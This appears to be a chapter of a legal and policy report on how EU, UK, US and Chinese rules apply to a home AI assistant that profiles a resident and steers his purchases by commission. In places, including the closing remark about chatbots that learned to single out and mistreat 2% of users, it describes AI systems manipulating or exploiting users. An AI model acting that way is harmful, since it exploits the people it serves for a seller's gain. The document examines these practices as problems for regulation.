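The GDPR's best-known rule on profiling gives Tomek little protection. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national law permits. An automatic loan refusal would meet the threshold, but cooling a bedroom or picking a mattress almost certainly would not. *Digital Regulation*, a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, notes that the GDPR's specific duty to tell people about automated decisions has the same threshold. Tomek can ask for a copy of his data,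 but that duty doesn't entitle him to an explanation of why the screen chose this mattress.

In its guidelines on profiling, the Article 29 Working Party, a group of European regulators, accepts that ordinary targeted advertising usually falls below the threshold, but says it may not if the advertiser uses what it knows about someone's vulnerabilities. Its example is a person in financial difficulty who regularly sees adverts for high-interest loans. A mattress offer timed for a sleepless night is a little like that, though buying a mattress is much less risky than taking out such a loan.

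Article 22 would matter more if the label were shared outside the flat. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was itself making an automated decision when it calculated a score that a lender relied on heavily. By the same reasoning, a company that sold the label "poor sleeper, 80% confidence" to a health insurer could share responsibility if the insurer refused to cover Tomek.

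Article 21 of the GDPR is more useful to Tomek at home. Anyone can object to the use of their data for direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose, and the company then has to stop, even if the effects are trivial. But Tomek has to know about the profiling before he can object. The GDPR also relaxes several rights when an organisation can't identify the person, and if the whole flat shares one account, the company might truthfully say it can't tell which records are his.

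The GDPR also restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnicity or religion, and a seller would normally need explicit consent to use it. Sensitive data can include guesses. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even though the customer may be buying for someone else, so a label with 70% confidence might also qualify. It is harder to say whether sleeping badly is a fact about Tomek's health or just a habit. A court would more readily treat "insomnia" as health data, which gives the company a reason to choose a vaguer word.

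### Advertising and feeds under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries such as social networks and marketplaces. Even when users consent, it bans online platforms from showing adverts based on profiling that uses sensitive data, and from showing any profile-based adverts to people they are reasonably certain are children.

Two definitions may exclude the mattress promotion from these rules. An online platform spreads other people's material to the public, which covers a marketplace with outside sellers but not a company selling only its own furniture. An advert is something the platform promotes in return for payment. If the company earns its £40 only when Tomek buys, it could argue that nobody paid for the promotion and that the screen showed only a recommendation.

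Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also give each of their recommendation systems at least one option that doesn't use profiling. This is the closest EU law comes to the non-personalised mode that supporters of informed choice want, but users have to find and select it. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice of this option on Facebook and Instagram, which had been returning people to the profiled feed.

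Even if a user's choice to turn profiling off were lasting, a marketplace could still steer by commission. It could show the £40 mattress to everyone who made that choice, and the feed would still comply with the rule.

### What the AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the system also leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

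The commission ranking would probably fail several parts of this test. Showing one mattress before another may not impair anybody's judgement much, and overpaying by £50 is not a significant harm. If 100,000 customers each overpaid by £50, they would lose £5 million between them. The Act mentions harm to groups, but it is unclear whether many small losses add up to a significant harm. The Act's preamble says that common and legitimate commercial practices, for example in advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with other laws.

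The wording covers systems whose "objective" or "effect" is to distort behaviour, so it could apply to the recommender that shifted Tomek's taste from style A to style B, even though nobody planned the shift. An engineer's good intentions would not be a complete defence, but a regulator would still have to show that the technique was manipulative and that the new taste harmed Tomek.

A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. A tired man at half past three in the morning is in none of these groups unless his insomnia amounts to a disability. Extreme poverty would count as a specific economic situation, so an assistant that pushed ruinous credit on someone living in it would be a much clearer case.

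*The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* criticised the Act's early draft for focusing on subliminal techniques, citing a meta-analysis which found that subliminal stimuli had a small and statistically insignificant effect. Legislators added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the final text. They did not adopt the article's broader idea of vulnerability, which would include any measurable psychological difference that a company exploits, and they did not list harm to a person's time or autonomy. The broader idea fits personalised systems better than a list of vulnerable groups does, but a regulator would struggle to say whom it left out, because almost everyone differs from the average in some exploitable way.

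The Act also bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data (such as faces, and probably voices) to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, or sex life and sexual orientation. The ban does not cover inferring health, age or sex. An assistant that guessed Dalia's race from her voice could break this rule, but one that guessed Tomek's ethnicity from his name or his shopping would not, because neither is biometric.

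Another gap in the Act would affect Rosenberg's imagined glasses. The Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. Elsewhere, it classes such systems as high-risk and requires whoever uses one to tell the people exposed to it. But under the Act's preamble, physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions. These rules would therefore apply to a shop that waited until a customer looked interested, but might not if it waited until he looked tired.

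The bans have applied since February 2025. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, the rules for one large group of high-risk systems, which includes emotion recognition, now start in December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start in August 2028. The new law also added prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026, but these concern sexual deepfakes and child abuse material rather than commercial steering. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict and calls the changes more cosmetic than real. Someone worried about the kitchen screen could also conclude that little changed, but would think the requirements are too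 weak.

### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

EU consumer law has a lower threshold than the AI Act because a regulator doesn't have to prove significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits sellers from misleading or unduly pressuring consumers in ways that change their decisions. In judging pressure, regulators and courts consider, among other factors, whether the seller knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the buyer's judgement. That might cover the night-time offer. The breakfast offer would be lawful unless the screen was misleading, for example because it presented a paid-for choice as the best match for Tomek.

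The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Commission argues that the old rules predate the data and attention economy. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to take positions. The law would apply 12 months after entering into force, so even if they agreed within a year, companies would not have to comply until about the end of 2028.

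EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) goes through the proposal article by article. Several of its provisions bear on the flat:

- Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The DSA has a similar rule, but only for platforms, and it leaves out practices that the GDPR or the 2005 directive covers. The new rule would bind every trader with an online interface.
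- Article 12 would extend the DSA's two advertising bans to other traders, including a company that sells only its own furniture.
- Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader is reasonably certain that the customer is a child or vulnerable.

Article 10 would do the most to limit steering, because it applies even without significant harm or a profile. The proposal also lists ten banned designs, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The Commission could add to the list without a new law, and could itself fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some large cross-border infringements.

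In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. That ban would have covered Tomek's case, but Article 12 covers only children and sensitive data. Under Articles 12 and 13, traders need not process extra data to find out who is a child or vulnerable. This is sensible, since they would otherwise have to profile everyone to protect some of them. But a system can learn to make offers at half past three because they sell, without labelling anybody as tired, and its owner could then truthfully say it didn't know that the people receiving them were tired.

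Critics disagree about how the proposal treats vulnerability. The current test refers to infirmity, age and credulity, and the new one adds "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, is less impressed, and stresses that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. Her point seems right for a home assistant, because a few bad nights may make Tomek easier to sell to without being grave enough for a court to apply the new test.

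Both articles note that continuing to use a service would count as a commercial decision. A company could then act unfairly by keeping Tomek at the screen, even if he bought nothing. Sibony and colleagues add that the proposal covers shops as well as websites, despite its title. However, the Commission's power to update the banned practices would be limited to digital ones. Virtual barriers in a customer's glasses would probably count as part of an online interface, while lights that brighten the expensive aisle might not.

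### The unfinished changes to data law

The Commission proposed a separate digital omnibus in November 2025 to amend the GDPR and the rules on cookies, among other laws, but it is not yet law. The Council of the EU's press release *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and talks can begin once Parliament has agreed its own. *Ranking* (2026), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members of Parliament had tabled on the GDPR and cookies alone.

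The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that data would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could identify an individual from it. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council rejected this. The rejection matters for the flat because a narrower definition might have let a furniture seller treat a motion log stored under a code number as anonymous. The Council would also drop the consent requirement for cookies that measure audiences or keep a device secure.

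Its position on AI is more contentious. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the agreed text would let companies presume a legitimate interest in using personal data "in the context of AI", without asking for consent, even if the data is decades old. It says the safeguards the Council mentions, including the right to object, would have applied anyway. If noyb is right, the assistant company could train its sales model on three years of data about Tomek's nights without asking him, and it would be up to him to object.

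noyb's claim that companies could do "basically anything" is probably too strong. A lawful ground doesn't normally excuse a company from the GDPR's other principles, such as minimisation, and sensitive data has its own restrictions. But a presumption in the company's favour would still weaken the limits on reuse that critics of data collection rely on.

### American states and regulators

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Around 20 states have passed their own, and most let residents opt out of the sale of their data, of targeted advertising, and of profiling for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those about loans, housing or jobs. The threshold for profiling is close to the GDPR's, and the mattress example falls below it for the same reason.

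The opt-out from targeted advertising is also narrow, because most of these laws define targeted advertising as adverts based on a person's activity on other companies' websites and apps. The opt-out would not apply if the assistant company used its own sensors to choose offers for its own screen, but Tomek could object if the company sold the log to an independent furniture shop.

Some states restrict inferences more directly. California treats inferences that a company uses to build a profile as personal information, and its Attorney General concluded in 2022 that consumers can ask to see them even if the company generated them itself. Washington's My Health My Data Act goes further by covering health information that a company derives from other data, including through machine learning, and requiring consent unless the company needs the information to provide something the consumer asked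 for. The label "poor sleeper" would be easier to challenge in Seattle than in Dublin, and Tomek could sue the company himself. Dalia probably couldn't, since the law excludes people acting in an employment context.

New York law requires a business, with some exceptions, to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" when it uses a customer's data to set an individual price. A federal judge dismissed a challenge by retailers in October 2025, and the law took effect the following month. A shop would have to tell Tomek if it used his profile to add $10 to the price of a mattress, but not if it used the profile to steer him from a $500 mattress to a $700 one, provided that everyone paid the same price for each.

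EU law has required a similar notice since 2022 and has the same gap. EU anti-discrimination law also prohibits sellers from setting prices by characteristics such as race, sex or religion, according to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*. Disclosure alone may not change much in either place, since the "Sponsored" labels had little effect in the book experiment.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against any unfair or deceptive business practice, and has used this power against several makers of connected devices besides Vizio. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over charges that it kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and mishandled requests to delete data. Its camera company Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million over charges that staff could watch customers' private videos. Ring also had to delete the models and algorithms developed from videos it had reviewed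 unlawfully, which is an unusually strong remedy because it covers what a company has learned from data as well as the data it has stored.

In January 2025 the FTC announced a settlement with General Motors, which it accused of collecting and selling drivers' locations and driving habits without proper consent. Some of the data reached insurers through consumer reporting agencies. States also bring such cases. In December 2025 the Texas Attorney General sued five television makers, including Samsung and Sony, alleging that their sets recorded what people watched without valid consent.

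All of these cases were about collecting, keeping or sharing data. In the best-known FTC case about steering, Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle charges that it had used misleading screens to sign people up for Prime and made it hard for them to cancel. The FTC did not need to show that Amazon had tailored those screens to anyone.

To call a practice unfair, the FTC must show substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. Its long-standing policy is that a small harm to many people can be substantial. On this point the American test is more promising than the AI Act's, because 100,000 customers who each lost £50 would have a case together. But somebody would have to discover the ranking rule first, and most of the cases above began with practices that journalists, researchers or customers could see. State enforcers may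 have few people to look for hidden practices. Maryland, for example, has a single privacy attorney.

### Britain and China

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The ICO warns that a personalised tutor might use lesson data to infer a pupil's religious or philosophical views, and that developers would then need a separate legal condition for handling sensitive data. Under its guidance, a company is also processing sensitive data if it uses people's names because they suggest an ethnicity, in order to sell products to that group. The guess that Tomek is Polish would therefore need a justification, even if the guess is wrong.

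In June 2025 the ICO also published draft guidance for makers of smart products on how to ask for consent and explain what they collect. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies make significant decisions automatically on more grounds than before, as long as people can contest them and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data. British consumer law now allows the Competition and Markets Authority to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for unfair practices without first going to court.

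China's rules address steering more directly than most. Its 2021 privacy law requires companies that use automated decisions to market to people to offer an option that isn't based on their personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. It also bans using automated decisions to charge people unreasonably different prices. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to let users select or delete the labels used to recommend content to them, and prohibit algorithms that induce addiction or excessive spending.

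In Shanghai, Tomek could in principle delete "poor sleeper" and turn off profiled offers, whatever the company's size, but he would still need access to Ruth's account. The same rules require companies to promote "mainstream values", which the government defines. A state with the power to inspect and correct how companies steer people can also use that power to steer people itself.

Applied to the flat, the main rules compare as follows:

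| Rule | Logging Tomek's nights | Labelling him a poor sleeper | Showing him the £40 mattress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Needs a lawful ground and a clear purpose | Restricted if it counts as health data | He can object to marketing |
| Digital Services Act | Not covered | Not covered | Banned only as a platform's advert based on sensitive data |
| AI Act | Not covered | Banned only for certain traits inferred from biometrics | Banned only if manipulative and significantly harmful |
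| EU consumer law today | Not covered | Not covered | Banned if misleading or unduly pressuring |
| Digital Fairness Act, if adopted | Not covered | Not covered | Banned if the interface manipulates him or the advert uses sensitive data |
| Typical US state privacy law | Some limits | Consent needed in some states | Usually allowed with the company's own data |
| FTC Act | Banned if unfair or deceptive | Banned if unfair or deceptive | Banned if unfair or deceptive |
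| New York pricing law | Not covered | Not covered | Notice needed only if his data set the price |
| Chinese law | Needs a lawful ground | He can delete the label | He can refuse profiled offers |

### Proposals that go further

The law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a duty of loyalty, which would require companies that people trust with their data to act in those people's best interests. This duty would address the problem more directly than any existing rule. The assistant would have to show Tomek the mattress he is more likely to want, even though the company's expected commission would fall from £4 to £3. A regulator would not have to prove that the screen had deceived or harmed him.

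The main objection is that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, a point the law professors Lina Khan and David Pozen made against a similar idea in 2019. A business that makes its money by steering users can't be loyal to both users and shareholders, so courts would have to either dismantle the business model or accept a weak kind of loyalty. A shared flat adds another difficulty, because Ruth may want to know why the heating bill has risen and Tomek may not want her to. A narrow duty not to rank household suggestions by commission would avoid much of this, though it would also protect users less.

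Others would ban profiling for advertising altogether. Members of the US Congress introduced a bill along these lines in 2022, and some members of the European Parliament wanted a similar ban in the DSA. Such a ban would stop the company from using profiles to identify the poor sleepers among its customers. Opponents reply that small firms depend on cheap, well-aimed adverts, and that free services depend on the income from them. A shop selling only orthopaedic mattresses would suffer more than a supermarket. The ban would also not cover a persuasive chatbot that uses no profile, and it would give companies a strong reason to relabel their adverts as "suggestions" to avoid it.

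Non-personalised defaults would leave people free to choose profiling. In its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, asks that apps and websites not personalise content unless consumers want it, and that the law ban any personalisation that exploits vulnerabilities. The Commission considered a similar default for features designed to hold people's attention, such as autoplay and endless scrolling. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it rejected switching them off by default for everyone, partly over concerns about disrupting business models and consumers' experience. The Commission instead proposed giving people a way to switch them off.

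She finds this hard to accept and points out that 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in. That figure leaves out everyone who opposed action, so it can't show what the public wants. But she makes a good comparison with cookie banners. If companies make the switch awkward to use, people will get annoyed, and their annoyance will become an argument for weakening the law.

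The concern about consumers' experience has some force where personalisation is the product. Ruth bought the assistant so that it would learn her hours, and it would be a nuisance if the heating didn't follow them until she found the right menu. The concern is much weaker for the shopping screen, which she could switch on if she missed it. A default of this kind would also need a rule about what replaces the profile, since a standard catalogue can also rank products by commission.

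Independent auditors could check the ranking rule. The DSA already requires the largest platforms to undergo yearly audits and give approved researchers access to data for studying serious risks. Lawmakers could extend these duties to home assistants, which may never qualify as platforms. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* suggests "sludge audits" to find designs that change people's behaviour or preferences for the company's benefit.

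Companies object that auditors would see trade secrets and, in a home, the private lives of the residents. Testing the system with invented residents would avoid most of the second problem. There would have to be many of them, and they would have to be varied, because a system may mistreat only a small minority. The chatbots that learned to recognise 2% of their users, for example, mistreated only those users. Under the DSA, the platform also pays for its own audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has little reason to keep looking for harm to so few people.
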